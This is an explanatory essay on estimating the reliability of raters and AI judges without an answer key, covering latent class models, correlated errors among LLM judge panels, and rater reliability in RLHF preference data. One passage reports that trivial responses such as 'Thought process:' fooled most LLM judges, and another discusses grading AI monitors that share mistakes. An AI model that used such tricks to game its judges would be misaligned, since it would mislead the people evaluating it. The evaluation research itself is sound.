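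A model may not be identifiable even if it has at least as many frequencies as unknowns. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) note in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that people commonly believe otherwise, although Goodman had refuted this belief in 1974. His counterexample has three classes and four raters who can answer only yes or no. Each rater has an unknown probability of saying yes for each class, which makes 12 unknowns, and the class frequencies add two more. The raters' answer patterns have 15 independent frequencies, one more than the number of unknowns. But as the unknowns vary, the predicted frequencies of these patterns vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of error rates produce the same frequencies.

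A fifth yes-or-no rater solves the problem. Allman and colleagues combine raters into three groups and treat each group as one rater. Two yes-or-no raters together can give four different answers, so five raters can form groups with four, four and two possible answers. With three classes, the ranks of these groups can reach 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the 8 that Kruskal's condition requires. Four raters can reach only 7. Five raters are also enough for four classes.

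This result has exceptions, such as when one of the raters is guessing. Allman and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen set of error rates has zero probability of being an exception. They call this generic identifiability and consider it generally sufficient for analysing data. Bonald and Combes's result is still a reason for some caution, because inference can require enormous amounts of data when the error rates are close to an exception.

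Kruskal's theorem uses the frequencies of answers from three raters at once, which take more data to estimate than the frequencies for pairs. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that pairwise frequencies can be enough if each class has a specialist, a rater who sometimes recognizes that class and never mistakes another class for it. Whenever the specialist names the class, the item belongs to it, so the other raters' answers to those items reveal how they respond to items in that class. Nobody has to know who the specialists are, because their answers produce the most extreme patterns in the data. The method tolerates small departures from this condition.

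### Breaking the tie

In the yes-or-no case, choosing between the mirror solutions takes very little outside information. The most common approach is to assume that raters do better than chance. Hui and Walter need to assume this only of the established test, because its agreement with the new test then shows whether the new one also does better than chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume it of more than half the raters, and Bonald and Combes assume that the *q*s add up to more than zero.

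These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two are right 45% of the time. Their *q*s are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, so the sum is positive, but most of the raters are worse than chance. Bonald and Combes's assumption therefore selects the true solution, while Jaffe and colleagues' assumption selects its mirror image.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses the majority vote of its panel of language models to decide which inferred answer means yes and which means no. A wrong choice would be harmless because the paper uses the Dawid–Skene model only to measure how uncertain each verdict is, and a 96% probability of yes is as uncertain as a 96% probability of no. The choice would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the verdicts themselves.

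The assumption can also be true but hard to use. In a simulation by Bonald and Combes, 50 raters each labelled about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were right about 51% of the time. The first four plainly formed two opposing pairs, but the only evidence for which pair to believe was that the other 46 were right slightly more often than wrong. A majority vote was wrong on 47% of items, and ten rounds of EM from Zhang and colleagues' starting point were wrong on 40%. Bonald and Combes's method was wrong on 19%, close to the 18% for a rule given every rater's accuracy. When the 46 were right about 58% of the time, EM did as well as their method.

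Gold items make such an assumption unnecessary. If the correct answer is yes for the item where the 90% and 80% raters said yes and the 60% rater said no, that favours the competent solution over its mirror image by 24 to 1. A second such item raises the odds to 576 to 1. Measuring a 90% rater's accuracy from gold items alone would take about 100 of them, even for a standard error of 3 percentage points. So it makes sense to estimate the sizes of the *q*s from unlabelled items and use a few gold items to settle the sign. With more than two classes, gold items are needed from all but one class.

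Gold items matter much more when there are only two raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels that two language models gave to code comments. The labels from two raters aren't enough to determine their error rates, so the study takes its starting estimates from 400 human annotations and adds priors that favour accurate raters. Many solutions fit about equally well, and EM can stop at any of them, so its result depends heavily on those annotations and priors.

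A known base rate can also determine which solution is correct, unless it is 50%. If 80% of the items are yeses, the mirror solution is wrong because it implies that 20% are. A rough comparison may be enough. For example, knowing only that tuberculosis was more common in the sanatorium than in the school district would rule out the mirror solution there.

With a known base rate, it is even possible to estimate the accuracy of one rater working alone. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, give the formula for a rater who is equally accurate on both answers. If the base rate is *h*, the rater says yes correctly on a share *hp* of the items and wrongly on a share (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*). Setting the sum equal to the observed share of yes reports, *y*, and solving for *p* gives

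$$p=\frac{y-(1-h)}{2h-1}$$

A rater who says yes to 68% of items when the base rate is 80% therefore has an accuracy of (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%. We can calculate this because the rater has judged many items and we know their base rate. The hearer, by contrast, had reports on only one question, so her conclusion depended on her priors no matter how many reports she received.

The formula cannot estimate accuracy at a base rate of 50%, because every rater of this kind then says yes half the time, whatever their accuracy. It is also imprecise near 50%. At a base rate of 55%, an error of one percentage point in *y* changes the estimated accuracy by ten points. The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that the rater is equally accurate on yeses and noes. Without it, the rater who says yes to 68% of items could have an overall accuracy of 88%, by recognizing 85% of the yeses and every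 no, or 48%, by recognizing 60% of the yeses and none of the noes. Donmez and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead in such cases and even give a negative accuracy.

Outside information can also substitute for conditional independence, which all the results for several raters assume. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without this assumption or some other restriction, the answers of any number of language models are compatible with every base rate from 0 to 100%. But suppose an outside check establishes that one model is right on at least 90% of the items whose true answer is yes and at least 90% of those whose true answer is no. If it answers yes to 30% of the items, the base rate must be between 22% and 33%, whatever errors the model shares with the others.

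## When sources make the same mistakes

Two raters are each right 70% of the time, but one of them simply copies the other. A third rater, an expert who works alone, is right 90% of the time. Yes and no are equally common. The copies always agree, so *C*₁₂ is 1. Each of them agrees with the expert on 66% of items and disagrees on 34%, so *C*₁₃ and *C*₂₃ are both 0.32. The three-rater formula then gives

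$$q_1^2=\frac{1\times0.32}{0.32}=1\qquad q_3^2=\frac{0.32\times0.32}{1}=0.1024$$

That makes the copies 100% accurate and the expert 66% accurate.

The formula assumes conditional independence, under which two raters who agree more often than chance must both be responding to the truth. It therefore counts their shared mistakes as accuracy. The expert's estimated accuracy of 66% is really her rate of agreement with the copies. Anyone who labelled items using these estimates would side with the copies whenever the expert disagreed, and would be right 70% of the time instead of 90%. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives such estimates for three medical tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

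Much less copying is enough to do damage. Suppose the second rater copies the first on a random share of the items and otherwise answers independently, still with 70% accuracy. With unlimited data, the formula gives these estimates:

| Share of items copied | Each of the first two raters | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| 10% | 75% | 82% |
| 19% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 88% | 71% |
| All | 100% | 66% |

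If the second rater copies more than about a fifth of the answers, the expert comes out as the worst of the three.

Raters can also make the same mistakes without copying or meeting each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common medical reasons. Two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or every test may be more likely to miss a mild case than a severe one. The agents in Laputa make a similar error when they count two neighbours with the same evidence as independent.

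### Two explanations for the same reports

With three raters, you can't detect the copying from the reports alone, because two perfect raters and an independent one who is right 66% of the time would produce exactly the same frequencies of answers.

If we add a fourth rater, who works alone and is right 80% of the time, different trios give conflicting estimates of rater 1's accuracy. The reports from raters 1, 2 and 3 imply that she is always right, while those from raters 1, 3 and 4 imply that she is right 70% of the time. No set of four accuracies fits all the reports if the raters make mistakes independently, so some of them must be sharing mistakes.

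We still can't tell from the reports which ones. Perhaps raters 1 and 2 are copies, and raters 3 and 4 are right 90% and 80% of the time. Or perhaps raters 1 and 2 are perfect, and raters 3 and 4 are right only 66% and 62% of the time and tend to go wrong on the same items. Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of answers, so no amount of data can show which is correct. Rater 3 is the most accurate of the four under the first explanation but only third under the second.

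On 23% of items, raters 1 and 2 give one answer and raters 3 and 4 give the other. Learning the correct answer to one of these items would very probably rule out the wrong explanation, because raters 1 and 2 are right on only 6% of them if they are copies and on all of them if they are perfect.

### Diagnostic tests

Medical statisticians have tried to avoid the problem by building dependence between tests into the model. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that estimates of the tests' error rates and the disease's prevalence can still be biased if the model assumes the wrong form of dependence. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not show which form is right.

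They considered two forms of dependence. In the random-effects model, each person has a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution, that raises or lowers their chance of a positive result on every test. In the finite mixture model, every test correctly classifies some people, the clear cases, and the tests make independent errors on everyone else.

In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard later compared these models by simulation. In one run, 4,000 people took six tests. A tenth of them had the disease, and each test missed 10% of cases and gave a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. The errors followed the random-effects model. The table shows what three models inferred from the results. The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the data, and higher is better.

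| Model | Log-likelihood | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −5,283 | 13.2% | 2.7% |
| Random effects (correct) | −5,063 | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Finite mixture | −5,064 | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| True values | | 10% | 5% |

The data rule out independence. In this simulation, about 2.4% of healthy people had a hidden score so high that each test had a more than 50% chance of giving them a false alarm. A model that assumes independence has to attribute several positive results in one person to disease, which is probably why its estimate of the false alarm rate is too low.

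But even with 4,000 people, the data barely distinguish the other two models. The data are less than five times as probable under the correct model as under the finite mixture. Yet the estimated share of missed cases is twice as high under the finite mixture. Choosing the model that fit better wouldn't have improved the estimate here, since the finite mixture, though wrong, came slightly closer to the true 10%.

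Most studies have fewer than six tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarizes earlier simulations in which the two forms of dependence were usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

Erosheva and Joutard also fitted the models to real data from 4,583 women who had each taken six tests for chlamydia. All six tests were negative for 4,328 women and positive for 87. The test called GenProbe missed 22% of infections according to the random-effects model, but 11% according to the finite mixture. The two models scored almost the same on one measure of fit (48.6 and 48.7, where lower is better), but random effects scored better on another, with 42 against 76. This gives some reason to prefer the higher figure, though the simulations suggest that fit alone is not a reliable guide.

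Albert and Dodd, quoted by Erosheva and Joutard, advise reporting "a range of estimates from various models of diagnostic error". For GenProbe, that would mean saying that it misses between a tenth and a quarter of infections. A range is less satisfying than a single figure with a small standard error, but more honest, because the standard error leaves out uncertainty about which model is right.

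The estimates can still be useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found by simulation that wrongly assuming independence still gives much better results than treating one imperfect test as the gold standard. Adding the true diagnosis for a small percentage of patients also helps. When Albert and Dodd did this in a follow-up study described by NIH, the US medical research agency, the estimated error rates hardly depended on which form of dependence they assumed.

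### Nine judges worth about two

Language models on a panel may make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies, because those companies train their models on much of the same text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items from each of three data sets. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the better of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

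With correct answers available, Kohli could measure directly how far the judges' mistakes coincided. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If each score has variance σ², the average score of *k* judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr)$$

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

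$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges are worth nine votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Enlarging the panel would hardly help, because *n* approaches 1/φ as *k* grows. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

To find out what this cost in accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same confusion matrices who made their mistakes independently.

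| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy expected under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel of nine improved on that by less than five points. On a yes-or-no question, three independent judges of that quality would reach 75% by majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. It doesn't account for the possibility that judges who agree are making the same mistake, so it can give the most weight to the judges with the most typical errors.

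Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 9% of them. If the judges made errors independently, they would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

Part of the correlation could arise because some items are harder than others. Kohli allowed for this by estimating the confusion matrices separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. This explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. Difficulty may explain more than that, because the items people disagree on aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models. Whether difficulty causes the correlation matters little for the vote, since the nine judges are still wrong on the same items.

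Some of the "mistakes" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed about most. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same data. The comparison favours people, because the answers treated as correct are the ones most of them chose.

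Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their mistakes less correlated. The average correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Asking all nine to reason step by step before answering had a similar effect and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%.

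All nine judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for later models. But higher accuracy alone doesn't seem to stop judges from making the same mistakes. On a fourth data set, where judges chose the better of two responses, the majority was right 93% of the time, but the panel was still worth only two independent votes.

Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes for every panel. This number is useful, but it treats all pairs of judges alike. If the two copies and the expert were equally accurate, it would be 1.8, even though they are two separate sources. More importantly, calculating φ requires the correct answers. The judges' rate of agreement can't be used instead, because judges agree when they are accurate as well as when they make the same mistakes.

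### Modelling what the judges share

If every judge on a panel likes long answers, their scores will rise and fall together because of length as well as quality. Dawid and Skene's model allows only one hidden cause, so it can't separate the two. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds further hidden causes, called confounders, and is designed to separate them from quality without an answer key.

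Their method begins with Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry of Θ is zero if two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known. If hidden causes are at work, few entries will be zero, but the matrix still has a simple structure:

$$\Theta=S-L$$

*S* represents direct links between particular judges and is mostly zeros. *L* comes from a few hidden causes that each affect many judges. An algorithm looks for the simplest *S* and *L* that together reproduce the data.

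The method then has two versions. CARE-SVD splits *L* into separate directions, treats the strongest as quality, and weights the judges accordingly. CARE-Tensor uses *S* to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It can then apply the three-group calculation that Zhang and colleagues used to find a starting point for EM, but with four hidden classes: good and bad answers, each with and without the confounder. The probability that an answer is good is the sum of the probabilities of the two "good" classes.

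Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small language models. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on six data sets. In CivilComments, the models judge whether a comment is toxic, and in the others they compare two responses.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
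| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six, in one case by 21 points, but CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know which version to use on a given data set, although the results favour CARE-Tensor for this kind of task.

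CARE-SVD had the smallest error on each of six other data sets, where judges gave numerical scores. The largest reduction in error the paper highlights, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. On that data set, averaging the scores did much better than voting, and CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than that of averaging.

CARE-Tensor also resisted some attempts to fool the judges. When a response consisted only of the phrase "Thought process:", the majority of judges marked it correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. But when the response was only the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor accepted it 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the majority.

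The hidden causes are unlabeled, so treating the strongest as quality is a guess, much like assuming that most raters do better than chance. If the judges' shared preference for long answers affects their scores more than quality does, CARE-SVD will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely, or choosing the cause that affects all the judges most evenly. The second remedy would fail if every judge liked long answers equally. To see what the confounders represented, the team compared them with features of the text. In a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In another data set, the confounder's correlation with length was only 0.12, so it is much less clear what it represented.

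Kohli doubts that methods like CARE can correct a panel's shared mistakes, because judges from different families are almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same family. But CARE is designed for influences that affect judges from every family, so this objection isn't decisive, and Kohli didn't test CARE. For 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, at least one judge gave the right answer, so a better way of combining the answers is possible in principle. It would have to identify a judge who is right on each item, though, and weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

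### A warning from irrational numbers

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) proposes a test that can reveal, from the votes alone, that raters' errors are not independent. It treats the raters as if they had sat a multiple-choice exam. Because the exam has a finite number of questions, the share whose correct answer is yes, and the share of those that a rater got right, must be ratios of whole numbers. If three raters' errors are independent, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes can be calculated from the covariances of their answers, as in Jaffe and colleagues' equation for the base rate. The covariances are also ratios of whole numbers, but solving the equation involves a square root, which may be irrational. If the calculated share is irrational, it can't be correct for a finite exam, so the raters' errors on that exam were not independent.

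The logic is sound, but the test is too strict to be much use by itself. It requires independence to hold exactly in the answers given. If one rater is right on nine of ten yeses and another on seven, both would have to be right on exactly 6.3 of them, which is impossible. Even raters who have never met will nearly always fail by chance, and an irrational result doesn't show how serious the failure is.

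The test can also miss the worst cases. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that some correlated raters produce rational estimates, and exact copies always do. In the example with two copies and an expert, the formula gives accuracies of 100% and 66%, which are rational but quite wrong. One of his proposed uses is to grade AI systems that monitor other AI systems, which would avoid an endless chain of further monitors, but monitors that all make the same mistakes could pass the test and receive perfect grades.

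His experiment is more encouraging about what raters can do when their errors are nearly independent. He trained small neural networks to predict from US census records whether someone had a job. To reduce the correlation between their errors, he trained each network on different people and gave it three attributes that the others did not receive. The correlation was then only about 0.02.

Three of the networks classified 20,000 records, of which exactly 10% belonged to the rarer class. A majority vote put 18% of the records in that class, while the algebraic method estimated 9%. The method also showed that when two networks chose the rarer class and the third didn't, the third was usually right. Labels based on its estimates are correct for 91.4% of the records, compared with 85.0% for the majority vote. Putting every record in the more common class would be correct for 90%, which is better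 than the majority vote and only slightly worse than the algebraic method.

Because the networks were separated, each had only a fraction of the available information and was right only about 65% of the time on each class. Corrada-Emmanuel also warns that for some tasks it may be impossible to train three networks with independent errors. Someone who uses commercial language models as judges can't divide up the models' training data, and Kohli's results suggest that using models from different companies is a poor substitute.

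## Estimating the reliability of people who compare AI outputs

Kohli's judges were language models, but people judge AI outputs too, and developers train chatbots on their choices, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing answers is easier than writing a perfect one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

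In one comparison from PRISM, a public data set of people's choices between AI responses, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

The reward model's training normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

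$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(r_A-r_B)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The output with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Training searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

This formula has no term for the rater. Researchers normally pool everyone's choices as if one person had made them all. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out that several influential RLHF studies did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed with each other 23% to 37% of the time.

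A simple way to let raters differ is to give each rater *j* a rationality parameter, *b*:

$$P(A\text{ preferred by rater }j)=\sigma\bigl(b_j\,(r_A-r_B)\bigr)$$

A rater with *b* = 0 guesses at random, one with a very large *b* almost always picks the answer with the higher reward, and one with a negative *b* picks the answer with the lower reward more often than not. Reliability depends on how close the comparison is, so a single probability can't describe it. A rater with *b* = 1 is right 73% of the time when the gap in reward is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. The parameter also determines how much a rater's vote should count. If one answer is better than the other by a known amount but we don't know which, a rater with *b* = 2 who prefers A exactly balances two raters with *b* = 1 who prefer B.

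Pooling does limited harm when the same mix of raters judges everything. Suppose half the raters have *b* = 2 and the other half guess. The better answer then wins 69% of the votes when the gap is 1 and 75% when it is 3. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled votes estimates these gaps as 0.8 and 1.1, which is the right order but badly underestimates the larger gap. Pooling does more harm if the guessers judge mostly legal questions and the careful raters mostly medical ones, because the reward model will then give good and bad legal answers similar scores.

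### What comparisons leave open

Only the product of a rater's reliability *b* and the reward gap affects the rater's choices. A rater with *b* = 2 facing a gap of 0.5 and a rater with *b* = 1 facing a gap of 1 both prefer the better answer 73% of the time, so we cannot tell from that figure whether the rater is reliable or the comparison is easy.

Adding a second rater lets us estimate the ratio of the two raters' *b* values, but not the values themselves. Suppose that on comparisons of the same kind, one rater prefers A 73% of the time and another 88%. Their log odds are about 1 and 2, so the second rater's *b* is about twice the first's. The values could be 1 and 2 with a gap of 1, or 10 and 20 with a gap of 0.1. More raters would give us more ratios, but the scale would still be unknown.

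In practice nobody answers the same question often enough to reveal a percentage, so the estimates have to come from a reward model that treats many different comparisons as similar. Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters to label the same items, but a reward model can link raters who have no comparison in common, much as Raykar and colleagues' classifier did for radiologists. However, each rater is then measured against the reward model's predictions, which reflect any mistakes the model has learned from the other raters.

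Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the choices unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every *b* and every reward. The unknown constant is harmless. The unknown scale is nearly harmless, because it doesn't affect which answers rank highest, and developers can adjust the penalty in the final stage of training to suit it. The unknown sign is another case of label swapping, and a developer who got it wrong would train the chatbot to give the worst answers it could.

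Researchers usually settle the sign by assumption. The survey by Liu and colleagues allows *b* to be any real number, while Freedman and colleagues require it to be zero or more. They also show how to estimate it from a pair of items when we know which one is better. If a rater picks the better item with probability *P*, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b_j\times\text{gap}$$

Asking every rater about the same pair puts their estimates on the same scale, and knowing the size of the gap gives the actual value of *b*. The team tested the method on two simulated raters with *b* at 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is accurate enough to tell the two raters apart but not to measure *b* precisely.

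A value of *b* can be interpreted only alongside the rewards, or utilities, being compared, and this can cause confusion even in a careful study. In the team's simulated vaccine trial, the "raters" are COVID-19 tests, with *b* at 0.36 for a symptom survey and 2.54 for a laboratory PCR test. If the gap in utility is one unit, the survey is right 59% of the time and the PCR test 93%, both believable figures. But the simulation gives a patient without symptoms a utility of 8 and a patient with a fever 0.5. With that gap of 7.5, the same values of *b* make the survey right 94% of the time and the PCR test practically infallible.

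### Preferences and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, perhaps badly. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify the two parts. A person who always picks A might want A and choose well, want B and choose as badly as possible, or want neither and pick A out of habit.

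Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones, because the strange ones are about as simple as the sensible ones. To infer what people want, an observer has to assume something about how their choices relate to their wants, and the observer can't get that assumption from the choices alone.

The Bradley–Terry model with a parameter for each rater makes a very strong assumption of this kind. It allows raters to be irrational only by being more or less noisy (or consistently reversed), which is why it leaves so little undetermined. Suppose all the raters tend to choose the longer of two answers. The model can then fit their choices only by assigning higher values to longer answers, because no set of values for *b* can represent this shared preference as a mistake. Length may be valuable, or long answers may merely look thorough to a tired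 reader. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove a similar preference for length from panels of AI judges.

### Dawid and Skene's method on preference data

One can estimate a confusion matrix for each rater instead of *b*. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this for two public data sets in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, with an average of four judgments per comparison, and HelpSteer2 contains 11,824 comparisons. They reduced every judgment to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and used EM to estimate the annotators' error rates and the most probable answer to each comparison.

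They then trained chatbots on these inferred answers, leaving out the inferred ties and giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. Before rescaling, a unanimous comparison has a consistency score of 1, while a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters has 0.03.

The training methods were direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A language model compares the chatbot's answers to these prompts with those of an earlier version of GPT-4. The first figure in each cell is for training on a simple vote, and the second is for training on the inferred answers.

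| Data set and method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% → 46.6% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% → 37.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% → 53.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% → 36.7% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% → 26.1% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% → 41.8% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

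Including two measures from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the new method does better than the simple vote in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the simple vote does better in the other four, all with Qwen. But only 15 of the gains are statistically significant, and ten of those are with SimPO. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, still leaves Llama worse than it was before training. With DPO and IPO, the gains are mostly a point or two.

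It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. On MultiPref, the simple vote produced ties on 12% of comparisons, while the new method inferred ties on 29%. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. The team dropped ties, which left 9,177 MultiPref comparisons for training with the simple vote and 7,424 with the new method. The chatbots may have improved because the new method discarded contested comparisons, which one could do from the votes without estimating anything about the voters.

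Huang and colleagues also tried filtering out judgments whose annotators had said they were unsure. This raised Llama's win rate with DPO to 45.2%, about half of the full gain. But it removed only 4% of the judgments, so the two ways of filtering aren't directly comparable. Dropping the 29% of comparisons with the closest votes would have been a better test.

Another experiment tested the two parts of the method separately. Using the inferred answers without the extra weighting gave 45.4%, while using the weighting with the simple vote gave 42.5%, lower than plain DPO. So the inferred answers, including the inferred ties, seem to account for most of the benefit.

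The reliability scores are harder to assess. An annotator's score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, so an annotator whose answers have nothing to do with the truth scores 0.33. On MultiPref the average was 0.65, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but most of them had labelled very few comparisons. Their low scores reflect a lack of data more than poor skill, and priors like those Pullin and colleagues recommend would have pulled the scores towards the average.

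HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the team treated the position of each judgment in the list as if it were an annotator. The HelpSteer2 scores, which range from 0.48 to 0.70, therefore describe positions rather than people. The six positions differ systematically. For instance, the first three contain higher and less varied scores. The team takes this as a sign that the positions carry useful information. They may, but that information needn't be about anyone's reliability. If the later positions were filled mainly when the earlier raters disagreed, they would contain harder comparisons and look less reliable for that reason.

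The same problem can affect real annotators. The team writes that the scores account for how difficult comparisons are, so that annotators who receive many ambiguous ones aren't unfairly penalized. This is true only to the extent that the method classifies ambiguous comparisons as ties, because Dawid and Skene's model doesn't otherwise account for difficulty.

The annotators' scores and the inferred answers were not checked against gold items. The evidence for them is that the resulting chatbots win more often on both benchmarks, as judged by another language model. MultiPref's annotators include ordinary workers and domain experts, so seeing whether the experts scored higher would be at least a partial check.

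### Questions with a clear answer

The most direct way to estimate annotators' reliability is to include gold items, whose correct answers are known, among the comparisons. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to choose these items when the results decide which annotators earn a bonus. They conclude that gold items should have very clear answers and look like ordinary items.

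Test questions need to be disguised because annotators who recognized them could be careful on those alone. They also need to be clear-cut because a company can use only a few. Suppose committed annotators give the expected answer to a clear-cut question 98% of the time and careless ones toss a coin. With eight such questions, a rule that allows one mistake passes 99% of the committed annotators and fewer than 4% of the careless ones. If the questions were so close that committed annotators gave the expected answer only 60% of the time, it would take about 270 questions to limit the share of committed annotators who fail and the share of careless ones who pass to 5% each.

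Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. They found that their questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, in which participants must give a particular response to prove they are reading.

Clear questions separate careful raters from careless ones, but hardly separate good raters from mediocre ones. When the gap is 6, a rater with *b* = 1 is right 99.8% of the time and a rater with *b* = 0.6 is right 97% of the time, so both will usually pass. On ordinary comparisons with a gap of 1, they are right 73% and 65% of the time. The questions also need correct answers, and the team selected its questions with the help of a reward model that learned from earlier raters. This is probably safe for clear-cut cases, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that most raters share.

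Experts can instead inspect a sample of each annotator's ordinary work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large the sample has to be. In their model, an annotator considers a certain share of the comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. Even an ideal inspector, who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer, needs between 100 and 500 comparisons per annotator on three of the four data sets, because most of the comparisons are close. For an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and a company that could pay experts to check that much might as well pay them to do the labelling.

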